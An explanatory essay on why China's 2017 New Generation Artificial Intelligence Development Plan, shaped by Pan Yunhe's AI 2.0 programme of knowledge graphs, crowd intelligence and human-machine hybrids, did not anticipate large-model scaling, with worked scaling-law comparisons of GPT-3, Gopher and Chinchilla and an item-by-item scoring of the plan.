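# Why China's 2017 AI plan did not anticipate large-model scaling

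## The 2017 plan and the large-model approach

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, completed a national strategy called the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. Its best-known aim is to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. AI advanced very fast in the following years, but mostly through an approach that the plan covered only briefly. Companies trained very large neural networks on very large amounts of text and other data, which gave the networks a wide range of abilities. Such networks are called large models (in Chinese, *da moxing*). ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made the approach famous.

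### The plan and its targets

China's State Council issued the plan, *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017), as document 35 of that year and instructed every province and ministry to carry it out. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated it into English within two weeks in *Full Translation*. The plan is long and, besides research, covers courts, farms, elder care, school lessons, military uses, tax breaks and ethics. It sets targets for three dates.

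| By | Standing of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced world levels | Over 150 billion yuan ($22 billion) | Over 1 trillion yuan ($148 billion) |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) | Over 5 trillion yuan ($740 billion) |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications all lead the world | Over 1 trillion yuan ($148 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan ($1.48 trillion) |

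The dollar figures come from The Diplomat's *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017) and are conversions at the exchange rate of the time. The yuan targets imply that the core industry would grow by 20 to 22 per cent a year through the 2020s. The research targets are much vaguer. China aimed for "important progress" in a list of fields by 2020, breakthroughs in AI that learns autonomously by 2025, and major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence by 2030.

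The State Council put the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of carrying out the plan. The ministry was to run one large new research project, with existing programmes supporting it. The plan also called for annual assessments and for adjustments in light of "new trends in technological development", so it allowed for developments that its drafters had not foreseen.

The plan's research agenda came from an earlier programme called AI 2.0, whose leading figure was Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, argued that the internet, sensors and big data had changed the conditions for AI so deeply that the field was entering a new stage, and he proposed five research directions for China. The same five appeared about seven months later in the plan's target for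 2020. The programme and the plan also shared people. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2020), including Pan, describe themselves in *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* as experts who took part in various stages of the plan, and they thank the academy's project "AI 2.0 in China". In November 2017 the science ministry announced a 27-member committee, headed by Pan, to advise it on AI, according to Murphy, in *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. Two months later, Pan (2018), in *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, opened a journal issue on his own programme with a summary of the plan's goals.

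Of the five directions, big-data intelligence means turning large amounts of data into knowledge and using that knowledge to make decisions. Pan's example was AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Crowd intelligence (also translated as swarm, group, mass or collective intelligence) is problem-solving by many people and machines linked online, as in Wikipedia or EyeWire, a game in which 165,000 volunteers helped map the nerve cells of the retina. Cross-media intelligence is the joint processing of text, images, sound and video. Hybrid-augmented intelligence covers systems in which people and machines reason or act together, such as a surgeon working with a robot. Autonomous systems are machines that operate by themselves, such as driverless vehicles, drones and factory equipment.

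Besides these five, the plan's list of basic theories has three more headings, for high-level machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing. The word "knowledge" recurs throughout the agenda. The English translation has "big data-driven cognitive learning", but the Chinese is closer to "knowledge learning driven by big data". Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020), an article about the paper by Wu, Lu and colleagues, also describes the plan's focus as transforming big data into structured knowledge and supporting human decisions. A few months before the plan, Pan's *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (2017) defined AI 2.0 as more explainable, robust, open and general than existing AI, because it would combine learning from data with guidance from knowledge.

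### How a large model predicts a word

A language model's basic task is to predict what comes next in a text, such as "are missing" after "The keys to the old cabinet".

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of the six words here is probably one token, while a rarer word such as "cabinetmaking" might need two or three. The software then turns each token into a list of numbers and feeds these into a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function (one common choice turns every negative number into zero). Most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training can adjust, are these weights. A large model has billions of them. The network's final output is a probability for every token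 in the model's vocabulary, perhaps 40 per cent for "are", 30 per cent for "were" and 5 per cent for "is".

A new network starts with random parameters, so its predictions are useless. During training, a program compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and computes an error, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If the right token was "are" and the model gave it a probability of 5 per cent, the error is about 3.0; at 40 per cent, it is about 0.9. The program uses calculus to find which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, moves each one slightly in that direction, and repeats the process on more text.

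This training doesn't require people to label the text, because the text already contains the answers, so engineers can train a model on a large part of the internet. They call this stage pretraining. Afterwards they adapt the model to particular uses, such as translation or conversation, with far less data.

Training a network to guess the next word can lead to something one might call intelligence, because good guesses draw on many kinds of knowledge. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", the network has to register that the subject is "keys", though "cabinet" is nearer. To continue "The capital of Peru is", it needs some geography, and to complete the last line of a worked sum it needs some arithmetic. Pretraining rewards all of this at once. The model learns the grammar and geography without anyone writing them in, and they end up spread over its parameters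 in a form that people find hard to read.

In knowledge engineering, by contrast, people or their programs record explicit statements that anyone can inspect and correct. A knowledge graph, which is a database of entities and the relations between them, might link the entries "key" and "lock" by the relation "opens". AI 2.0 was meant to extract such knowledge from data automatically, and the plan calls for knowledge graphs on a scale of billions. This approach and the large-model approach both start with a great deal of data, but only this one aims to turn the data into explicit statements.

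The transformer is the type of neural network behind most large models. Before 2017, the leading networks for text typically read one token at a time and carried a running summary forward. By the time such a network reached "cabinet", it might have lost much of its information about "keys". These networks were also slow because each step had to wait for the previous one. For each token, a transformer computes how much weight to give each of the other tokens available to it, then adds in their numbers in proportion to those weights. This operation is called attention. It lets a trained transformer draw heavily on "keys" when it processes "cabinet", no matter how many words separate them. During training, chips can perform attention for every position in a passage at the same time.

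*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), written mostly by researchers at Google, presented the transformer as an advance in machine translation. On a standard English-to-German test, the transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine's output overlaps with human translations. This was more than 2 points above the best earlier result. For English to French, it set a record for a single model after three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips, a small fraction of the computation used to train the best earlier models. It also performed well at analysing the grammar of English sentences.

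The design's efficiency turned out to matter more than its translation scores. A network that trains efficiently on eight chips can be enlarged and trained on thousands. Scaling means improving models mainly by increasing parameters, data and compute together. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 such operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the report.

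### The order of events

Several steps led from the transformer to ChatGPT. In 2018 OpenAI built the first GPT by pretraining a transformer to predict the next token, then adapting it to several language tasks. Google's BERT, released a few months later, instead learned to fill in words missing from inside a sentence, such as "cabinet" in the example above. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its number of parameters, amount of data or compute. GPT-3, published that May, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as the first GPT, and could attempt many tasks from a few written examples, with no further training.

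| Date | Event | Months from the plan's release |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer | 1 before |
| July 2017 | China's State Council releases the plan | 0 |
| June 2018 | OpenAI publishes the first GPT | 11 after |
| October 2018 | Google publishes BERT | 15 after |
| January 2020 | OpenAI researchers publish their scaling-law paper | 30 after |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 | 34 after |
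| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 64 after |

The plan appeared about a month after the transformer paper. On 29 June 2017 the science minister, Wan Gang, announced that a national strategy for AI up to 2030 would come out soon (Ma and Zhang, 2017, *China intending to take lead with national AI plan*), and the State Council completed the text nine days later. A document that so many ministries had to accept must have been close to final when the paper came out, and the paper was about translation and grammar. The transformer's absence from the plan is therefore not evidence of poor judgement. The plan's treatment of ideas already familiar by 2017, such as learning from unlabelled data and using ever more compute, is better evidence.

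GPT-3 was released in 2020, the year of the plan's first set of targets, and ChatGPT was released well before the second set was due. Whatever the plan failed to anticipate therefore happened early in its term, when most of the research money had not yet been spent.

### Three senses of "anticipate"

People who disagree about whether the 2017 plan anticipated large models may only be using "anticipate" differently. The answer depends on which of three senses they mean.

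In the weakest sense, anticipating a technology means naming it or its main ingredients in the text. The plan does fairly well by this standard. Pretraining is a way of learning without labels, and the plan lists "unsupervised learning" as one of nine topics under high-level machine learning. Natural language processing has its own heading among the key technologies. But the plan names a great many things. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), an analysis by the plan's translators, compared it to "a Santa's list of desiderata and objectives" and noted that some phrases were there only to keep parts of the bureaucracy content. A mention in such a long list is therefore weak evidence of anticipation.

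Priority in funding is a stronger sense of priority, because a ministry that favours one line of research has less money for the others. The evidence for it is in the calls for proposals that followed the plan. An early example is the *科技创新2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*, the Ministry of Science and Technology's 2018 guide for applicants to the plan's main central research fund, known as the major project. It names the five directions as the project's focus and offers 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks, an average of about 54 million yuan each. A topic that the plan mentions but that gets no task of its own in calls like this one had little backing beyond the mention.

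The most demanding sense of anticipating large-model scaling is predicting how large models would become and how soon. In 2017, that would have meant saying, for example, that within three years a single network with more than a hundred billion parameters would handle many language tasks, and that within six the public would be using its successors every day. A government could use such a prediction to plan how many chips and how much electricity to buy, and by when. The plan gives dated figures for the AI industry's revenue, but none for the size of a model or the compute needed to train one. Its failure to meet this hard standard counts for much less if hardly anyone else met it in 2017.

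## How the plan's authors expected machine intelligence to be built

The plan lists research directions and targets but gives few reasons for choosing them. Most of the reasons are in papers that Pan Yunhe and his colleagues had published by early 2017. In his 2016 paper, Pan reviewed sixty years of AI and used lessons from its failures to argue for a new set of goals.

### Lessons from three setbacks

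Pan counted three major setbacks. The first was a 1973 report by the British mathematician James Lighthill, who found the results of AI research disappointing and thought that work on robots should stop. Pan replied only that the field was still in its infancy at the time.

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project was much larger. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry began it in 1982, hoping to build a machine that could reason with explicit knowledge, listen and speak. The design had 1,000 processing units working in parallel on logical inference. By 1992 the ministry had spent $850 million, and Pan judged that its engineers had made no breakthrough on the key technical problems. He concluded that innovation and software should drive AI and that hardware should support them.

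The 2017 plan has the same order of priorities. Its programme for key technologies makes algorithms "the core" and data and hardware "the foundation", in the translation by Creemers and colleagues. Pan's lesson has some merit. The Japanese engineers designed special machines for inference while ordinary commercial processors were improving so fast that the special ones soon lost their advantage. But these machines reasoned over explicit statements, so their failure may be evidence against that way of building AI as much as against putting hardware first. Pan didn't discuss this possibility or draw any lesson about governments choosing a technical direction for the next ten years, although the project was an obvious example.

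The third setback Pan described was Cyc, an American project begun in 1984 to write down human common sense by hand. Its staff entered everyday facts in formal language, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. According to Pan, search engines and big data then proved more powerful, and Cyc began to decline in the late 1990s. He concluded that human experts can't supply knowledge on a massive scale, so machines should acquire it automatically from their environment.

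AI 2.0 only partly fits its common description as old-fashioned knowledge engineering. As the lesson from Cyc shows, Pan rejected the most laborious part of that tradition, which was having experts dictate what they knew. The engineers who later built large models also rejected it, and like Pan they turned to the internet instead. Unlike them, Pan still wanted the machine to produce explicit knowledge from the data.

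His own history of Cyc gave some reason to doubt this. He noted that Cyc could draw on outside databases, including DBpedia, whose developers use software to extract facts from Wikipedia. Cyc declined even with this supply of automatically extracted facts. The early search engines that overtook it mostly matched and ranked raw text without first turning it into formal statements. A reader in 2016 could have concluded from this history that applying statistics to raw text worked better. But Google had added a knowledge graph to its search engine in 2012, so automatic extraction also looked like it had an industrial future.

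### From the information environment to new goals

Pan attributed all three setbacks to AI being out of step with its "information environment", meaning the networks, devices and data that surround it. He thought two forces drive the field: research, and this environment together with the social goals that come with it. He wrote that the environment "always has the stronger driving force".

Cyc fits this diagnosis well, since its staff were typing in facts while the web was filling up with them. The Fifth Generation project fits less clearly, and Lighthill's report hardly fits at all, because a field in its infancy would have disappointed a critic in any environment. Only one of the three cases fits well, so together they are weak evidence for "always".

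Pan then described a changed environment in which cyberspace had joined the physical world and human society as a third space, constantly exchanging information with both. He wrote that academic curiosity had driven much of the earlier research, but that companies and public services now wanted AI for traffic, medicine, logistics and manufacturing. He expected the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, to be challenged as a standard, because it deals only in symbols.

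His new goals follow from this if demand drives the field. Hospitals, factories and city governments rarely need an imitation of a human mind. A city government that wants shorter queues at junctions, for example, needs its cameras, traffic lights, drivers' phones and human controllers to work together. So Pan proposed that AI should move on from "using a computer to simulate human intelligence" to hybrid systems of people and machines, crowd systems, and even larger systems such as whole "intelligent cities".

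These goals also suited what China already had. More than 330 Chinese cities were building intelligent-city projects, a market Pan estimated at over 80 billion yuan, and sales of industrial robots had risen by 54 per cent to 56,000 in 2014. The Chinese Academy of Engineering was already working on intelligent cities, manufacturing and knowledge centres, and Pan recommended that AI 2.0 build on such work. The goals also included his own field. He wrote that Chinese scientists had proposed "cross-media computing", citing a 2008 paper he had co-written. This does not make the directions wrong, but it suggests that the argument from history was only one of the reasons for choosing them.

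Pan's emphasis on the environment has held up better than the goals he derived from it. Large models depended on two developments that AI researchers had not planned. The internet supplied most of the training text, and the video game market paid for the early development of the graphics chips used in training. But Pan valued the internet mainly as a means of sensing the world and connecting people. His paper doesn't consider whether a single neural network could acquire broad abilities by training on what people had written there.

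### From data to knowledge to decisions

The plan summarises the intended route as "from big data to knowledge, and from knowledge to decision-making". Pan had given a small industrial example. DeepMind's software controlled 120 variables in a Google data centre, including fans, windows and the cooling system, and by his account it improved power efficiency by 15 per cent.

Zhuang, Wu and Chen (2017) gave a fuller account in *Challenges and opportunities*, a review they wrote with Pan and published that January in a journal issue he edited. They expected AI to move from shallow computation to "deep neural reasoning", from models that learned only from data to models that combined data with structured logic rules, and from systems built for one task to artificial general intelligence. All three were close to the programme; Pan had thanked them in the acknowledgements of his 2016 paper.

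An example of the second change would be a program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. It might learn from thousands of reviews that people have already sorted, and also follow a rule that the part of a sentence after "but" counts for more, as in "The acting is good but the plot is dreadful". In his editorial for the issue, Pan called learning from data "bottom-up" and guidance from knowledge "top-down".

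The plan called for a "knowledge computing engine" to extract knowledge. In the translation by Creemers and colleagues, this software would discern concepts, discover objects, predict their attributes, find the relationships between them, and revise its model as knowledge accumulated. The resulting knowledge graphs would cover many disciplines and media.

Pan gave the example of IBM's Watson, which he described as screening millions of patient records to suggest diagnoses and treatments for leukaemia. For a simpler case, suppose a hospital has 100,000 records, one of which reads: "68, on warfarin for AF. Started cipro Monday. INR 5.8 Thursday." Warfarin slows blood clotting, and cipro (ciprofloxacin) is an antibiotic. INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Doctors usually aim for 2 to 3 in a patient like this, so 5.8 means a serious risk of bleeding. Turning such notes into useful advice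 takes several steps.

1. People choose the categories. Before a program can extract anything, someone has to decide which kinds of entity and relation the graph will contain. Here the entities might be patients, drugs, diseases and test results, and the relations might include "takes", "treats" and "strengthens the effect of".
2. The program recognises the entities. It has to work out that "cipro" is ciprofloxacin and that "AF" is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It can learn to do so, but typically from examples that people have labelled. One research paper in the journal issue, which Pan summarised in his editorial, dealt with ambiguous names by combining deep learning with labels from a crowd.
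3. The program looks for relations. Across many records, INR tends to jump when patients on warfarin start ciprofloxacin, so the program proposes the link "ciprofloxacin strengthens the effect of warfarin". But an infection can raise INR by itself, and patients who take antibiotics generally have infections. Someone must decide which comparison would separate the two causes, and how strong the evidence has to be before the link enters the graph.
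4. The program guesses missing links. A common method gives each entity and each relation a list of numbers. It adjusts them until, for every known link, the numbers of the first entity plus those of the relation come close to those of the second entity. With invented numbers, ciprofloxacin might be (1, 3), the relation "strengthens the effect of" (2, −1) and warfarin (3, 2). If a second antibiotic, clarithromycin, has similar links to the rest of the graph and ends up at (1.1, 2.9), the sum is (3.1, 1.9). That is very near warfarin, so the program proposes the same link for clarithromycin. The guess happens to be right, but a pharmacist would need to check it.
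5. People write the rules that lead to advice. The graph does nothing by itself when a doctor prescribes ciprofloxacin to another patient on warfarin. It needs a rule such as "if a patient takes drug A, and drug B strengthens the effect of A, warn anyone who prescribes B". The designers also have to decide how dangerous a combination must be to set off a warning, because doctors who see too many warnings start to ignore them.

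In a system like this, a doctor can check why a warning appeared by looking up the link and the records behind it, and someone can delete the link if it is wrong. Pan called deep learning very important but thought it lacked these advantages. He wrote that deep models are "hard to explain and generalize", where generalising means coping with cases unlike those in the training data. He proposed to fix both faults by turning data into explicit knowledge. The plan also calls for machine learning that people can interpret and that generalises well.

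However, the designers' choices limit what the machine can learn. Suppose the note had added that the patient had barely eaten since his wife went into hospital. Eating very little can also raise INR in people on warfarin, but the graph will leave out how little he ate unless its designers included a category for meals. A language model trained on the same notes has no such categories and can learn any pattern that helps it predict the next word. But its engineers couldn't simply find the link between the two drugs and delete it.

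Automatic extraction would therefore have saved much of Cyc's labour, because staff would no longer have had to type in each fact. But people would still have had to design categories, label examples, set standards of evidence and write rules for each new field. Pretraining needs much less of this work per subject, since predicting the next token is the same task in medicine, law and cookery.

Pan's best-known example, AlphaGo, doesn't fit the pipeline very well either. He credited the program with an "intuitive sense" of the next move, but its neural networks held that sense in their parameters. Nobody had turned it into explicit statements about Go, and AlphaGo won without them. People designed the search procedure that used the networks to look ahead, so AlphaGo did combine learning with human design. But the way it stored knowledge was closer to a large model's than to a knowledge graph's.

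Pan later accepted that parameters can hold knowledge. Wang, Yang and Pan (2024), in *Visual Knowledge in the Big Model Era*, described large models as extracting patterns from broad data "as implicit knowledge" and packing them into an "outrageous amount of numeric parameters". They still argued for what they called visual knowledge, a compact, interpretable way to represent visual concepts and their relations. By then Pan was presenting explicit knowledge as something large models lacked and could use.

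The programme's proponents knew about neural networks but still preferred explicit knowledge. Zhuang and colleagues cited the 2014 paper that brought attention, later the central operation of the transformer, into machine translation. They also cited work from that year on networks that turn one sequence of words into another. They believed that human knowledge had to be added to these methods.

Researchers outside Pan's circle held a similar view. In *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Towards third-generation AI"), Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020) of Tsinghua University in Beijing divided the history of AI into a symbolic tradition, which uses explicit rules, and a connectionist one, which uses neural networks. They argued that each captures only one side of the mind and that neither can reach real intelligence alone, so researchers must combine them. They submitted the paper in July 2020, less than two months after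 OpenAI published GPT-3.

### People in place of general machines

Pan thought machines could overtake people in specialised fields, but he wrote that their doing so in general intelligence was "unlikely to occur in the next 60 years", or before about 2076.

Pan offered no calculation or survey of experts for the sixty-year figure. The closest he came to a reason in the passage was a remark that human intelligence is biological and different from AI. He had just reviewed the field's sixty-year history, so he may have meant the number only as a round way of saying "not for a very long time". The forecast covers only machines that surpass people in general intelligence, so a program that performs many language tasks moderately well would not contradict it. Pan did not forecast when programs of that kind would arrive.

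Still, the forecast helps explain the rest of Pan's programme. A government that expects no such machine until the 2070s has little reason to prepare for one in a plan that ends in 2030. If it wants systems that can handle varied and unfamiliar problems sooner, it needs another source of general intelligence, and Pan proposed that people supply it.

In a hybrid system, the machine does what it is good at and a person supplies the judgement. Pan's formula for this was "1 + 1 > 2". The hospital system above would be a modest example, since the software finds a dangerous combination of drugs and a doctor decides what to do about it. In his 2017 editorial, Pan described a move from pursuing an intelligent machine to "high-level man-machine collaboration and fusion".

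Crowd intelligence applies the same idea to very large numbers of people. Pan borrowed a scale with three levels of difficulty. At the lowest, software hands out separate small tasks, such as labelling photographs. The middle level covers complex workflows, in which some people might check or build on others' work. The highest is a "problem-solving ecosystem", where participants tackle a shared problem that no one could have divided up in advance. Pan admitted that the theory was preliminary, but he expected this line of work to produce "unprecedented levels of AI". He kept working on the idea, and *Structure Analysis of Crowd Intelligence Systems* (Pan, 2023) begins from the claim that humanity advanced through better-structured crowds as well as growing individual knowledge.

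The plan adopts both ideas. It calls for technology to support nationwide crowd cooperation at a scale of tens of millions, and for algorithms that would give participants incentives to contribute. It forecasts that cooperation between people and machines will become the mainstream way of producing goods and services. It also says hybrid systems should learn and reflect at levels that "approach or exceed human intelligence", in the translation by Creemers and colleagues.

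The research papers in the January 2017 issue illustrate what this meant in practice. Besides the one on ambiguous names, Pan listed papers on assigning tasks to crowd workers as they arrive, modeling how software agents form coalitions, a design technique based on swarm intelligence, and combining cameras with other sensors in driverless cars. Judging by his summaries, none of the five was about what happens when engineers train a much larger network.

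AI 2.0 included machines that work without people, but Pan expected them to be specialised. He wrote that most robots modelled on living things had failed in use, and gave the example of a four-legged "mechanical mule" that the American military had tried before going back to unmanned combat vehicles. He thought it was easier and cheaper to automate equipment built for a particular job, such as a vehicle or a factory machine. In his scheme, the systems meant for broad problems included people as well as machines.

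Soon after Pan put superhuman general intelligence more than 60 years away, Zhuang and colleagues, including Pan, named artificial general intelligence as one of the directions in which AI was moving. In their English abstract, they described it as "the capability to learn from experience" in a general context. In the Chinese abstract, they used a bolder term, *qiang rengong zhineng* or "strong AI", which often means a machine with a mind like a person's. The two positions are compatible if learning from experience falls far short of surpassing people, or if they meant general intelligence as a distant goal. Either way, the programme's researchers wanted machines to become more general. They expected this to come from combining machine learning with human knowledge, and did not propose to achieve it by making the networks larger.

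## What scaling required and what the plan contained

Anyone who spends a whole computing budget on one very large model is relying on three beliefs:

- The model's error will fall by a predictable amount as its parameters, data and compute grow.
- Training on a single task, such as predicting the next token, will produce many different skills.
- One large training run will therefore achieve more than many small ones that use the same compute in total.

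By 2022 researchers had tested these beliefs closely enough to express parts of them in formulas, which make it easier to see how much of the approach the 2017 plan contained.

### How error falls with size

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) tested how error depends on model size by training transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. It measured error as L, the same logarithmic error that training reduces, averaged over many tokens. For models with plenty of data and training time, it fitted the formula below, where N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary.

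L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

The exponent, 0.076, determines how fast the error falls. Doubling N multiplies the error by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a reduction of about 5 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues fitted formulas of the same kind for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. By the compute formula, halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

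But the curves are also very regular, which matters more to someone planning a large run. The formula for parameters held over about six orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues could change the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the error. Engineers could therefore train a series of small models, draw a curve through their errors and estimate what a much larger model of the same design would achieve. The curve showed no sign of bending at the top of the range, though it must flatten before the error reaches zero. Its slope can also differ between experimental settings, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as "a local empirical model" and not as a theorem.

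Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data. They worked at DeepMind and fitted a formula with separate terms for the two, where D is the number of training tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra error from having limited parameters, and the third is the extra error from limited data. The researchers estimate the constants A, B, a and b from experiments.

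Training a model takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With a fixed amount of compute, doubling the number of parameters therefore halves the number of tokens the model can train on.

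Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. Given ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times as large and trained it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the number of tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed part of the disagreement to how the earlier experiments scheduled changes to the models' parameters. Training software usually makes big adjustments at first and small ones near the end. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model, so when they measured results partway through a run, the adjustments had not yet become small and the error was higher than it would have been in a short run with a schedule to match its length.

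Even the researchers who believed most strongly in scaling got the ratio of tokens to parameters wrong for about two years, so it would be unreasonable to fault a 2017 government plan for lacking the right one. It is fairer to judge the plan on whether it contained the idea that a model's size and ability are related at all.

### GPT-3 and Chinchilla

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in line with the earlier advice, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says led to models like GPT-3. To test the later advice, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with well under half as many parameters as GPT-3, on nearly five times as many tokens.

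Comparing the two with the formula requires good values for its constants, and the published ones were flawed. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of DeepMind's results from the colours of the dots in a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, which one of DeepMind's lead researchers confirmed, and that DeepMind's paper had rounded the exponents too much. DeepMind had also reported margins of error so narrow that it would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them. The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted ones imply about 20, in line with the ratio of 20 that DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

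With the refitted constants, GPT-3's predicted error is 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366, where N is 175 billion and D is 300 billion. The table shows the result for both models. The parts do not add up exactly to the totals because of rounding.

| | GPT-3 | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 175 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 20 |
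| Training compute (6ND) | 3.2 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Unavoidable error (E) | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Error from limited size | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| Error from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted error, refitted constants | 2.009 | 1.974 |
| Predicted error, original constants | 1.976 | 1.921 |

GPT-3's main weakness was a shortage of data, which added more than twice as much error as the model's limited size did. Comparing it with Chinchilla isn't quite fair, because Chinchilla also had nearly twice the compute. If OpenAI had used GPT-3's compute at 20 tokens per parameter, it would have trained a model with about 51 billion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a predicted error of 1.992. So about half of Chinchilla's advantage came from dividing compute better between parameters and data, and about half came from having more compute. The constants describe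 DeepMind's training text, so strictly the GPT-3 column is for a model of GPT-3's size trained on that text.

A difference of 0.035 means that the typical probability the model gives to the right token rises only from about 13.4 to 13.9 per cent. But on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3 got 43.9 per cent right and Chinchilla got 67.6 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

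A third model, DeepMind's Gopher, suggests that small falls in error don't fully explain large gains in ability. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens and scored 60 per cent. The formula puts its error only about 0.009 below GPT-3's, which can hardly explain a lead of 16 points. Something else, perhaps the choice of training text, must account for much of it. The formula predicts error well but is much worse at predicting exam marks. Human forecasters also found the marks hard to predict. A panel of 73 had expected the best score to be 63.4 per cent in June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

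A scaling law would have helped officials decide how much compute to buy and how to divide it, but they could not have used it to predict when machines would be able to pass law exams.

### Why one large run

The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla is also good evidence that many skills improve together. DeepMind gave the two models about the same compute and nearly the same design, and drew their text from the same collection. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. DeepMind had not worked separately on the subjects that improved. Kaplan and colleagues had found something similar for types of text. Their models' error was higher on books and Wikipedia than on web text by a roughly constant amount, and it fell on all three as the models grew.

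Knowledge engineering doesn't have this property. Adding a thousand links about drug interactions to a knowledge graph doesn't make it any better at contract law.

If skills do improve together, dividing the compute is wasteful. Suppose a ministry has as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-3 and shares it equally among 16 teams, the number of research tasks in the major project's 2018 guide. At 20 tokens per parameter, each team can train a model with about 13 billion parameters on 256 billion tokens, and the refitted formula gives an error of 2.10. A single team with all the compute would reach 1.99. That gap is about three times the one between GPT-3 and Chinchilla, and the ministry would have 16 mediocre general models that it couldn't easily combine into a good one. Dividing the compute might still be sensible if the teams worked on unrelated problems, such as drones and medical images,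 so the decision depends on whether one thinks a general model is possible.

Concentration also makes mistakes expensive. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that a laboratory can usually afford to train its largest model only once. It chooses the model's size and the amount of data in advance, using scaling laws fitted to much cheaper runs, which makes the large run less risky.

More compute now helps after pretraining too. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers software can check, such as sums and computer programs, and training adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Developers can also use more compute for inference, which means running the finished model. A model that writes out 10,000 tokens of working before it answers needs roughly 100 times as much compute as one that answers in 100 tokens. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model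 in September 2024, it reported that results improved steadily with more compute for either reinforcement learning or inference. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) divides the history into three phases: scaling up training, using compute for reasoning when the model is run, and building systems that combine several models or control machines in the physical world.

Heavy use also changes the best size for a model. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a given training budget, but it leaves out the cost of serving millions of users afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on far more tokens than the ratio suggests. The newer uses of compute have weakened the case for making each model as large as possible, but not the case for a general model, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning both start from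 a model that pretraining has already made capable.

### An item-by-item score

Most of the items below come from the plan's four boxes, which list research topics, platforms and infrastructure. A "near hit" is an item close to something that large models needed or achieved. A "different bet" is an item meant to solve a similar problem in a different way.

| In the plan | In large models | Score |
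|---|---|---|
| Data-driven models with language understanding "at the core" | Text was the main source of general skills | Near hit |
| Unsupervised learning | Pretraining needs no labels | Near hit |
| Data-driven models of general AI | This was the aim, but the plan named no method | Near hit |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Developers use it after pretraining | Near hit |
| Generating text in many styles, languages and fields | Large models do this | Near hit |
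| AI supercomputing centres and support for "large-scale training" | Essential, but the plan gave no size or purpose | Near hit |
| Knowledge graphs on a scale of billions | Models hold knowledge in their parameters | Different bet |
| Brain-inspired chips | Graphics chips and similar processors did most of the work | Different bet |
| Small-sample learning | Models learn from a few examples after pretraining on vast data | Different bet |
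| Machine learning that people can interpret | Models are hard to interpret | Different bet |
| Online cooperation among tens of millions of people | Training uses text that people have already written | Different bet |
| A relation between size and ability | The basis of scaling | Absent |
| Priority for one general model | The reason to concentrate compute | Absent |

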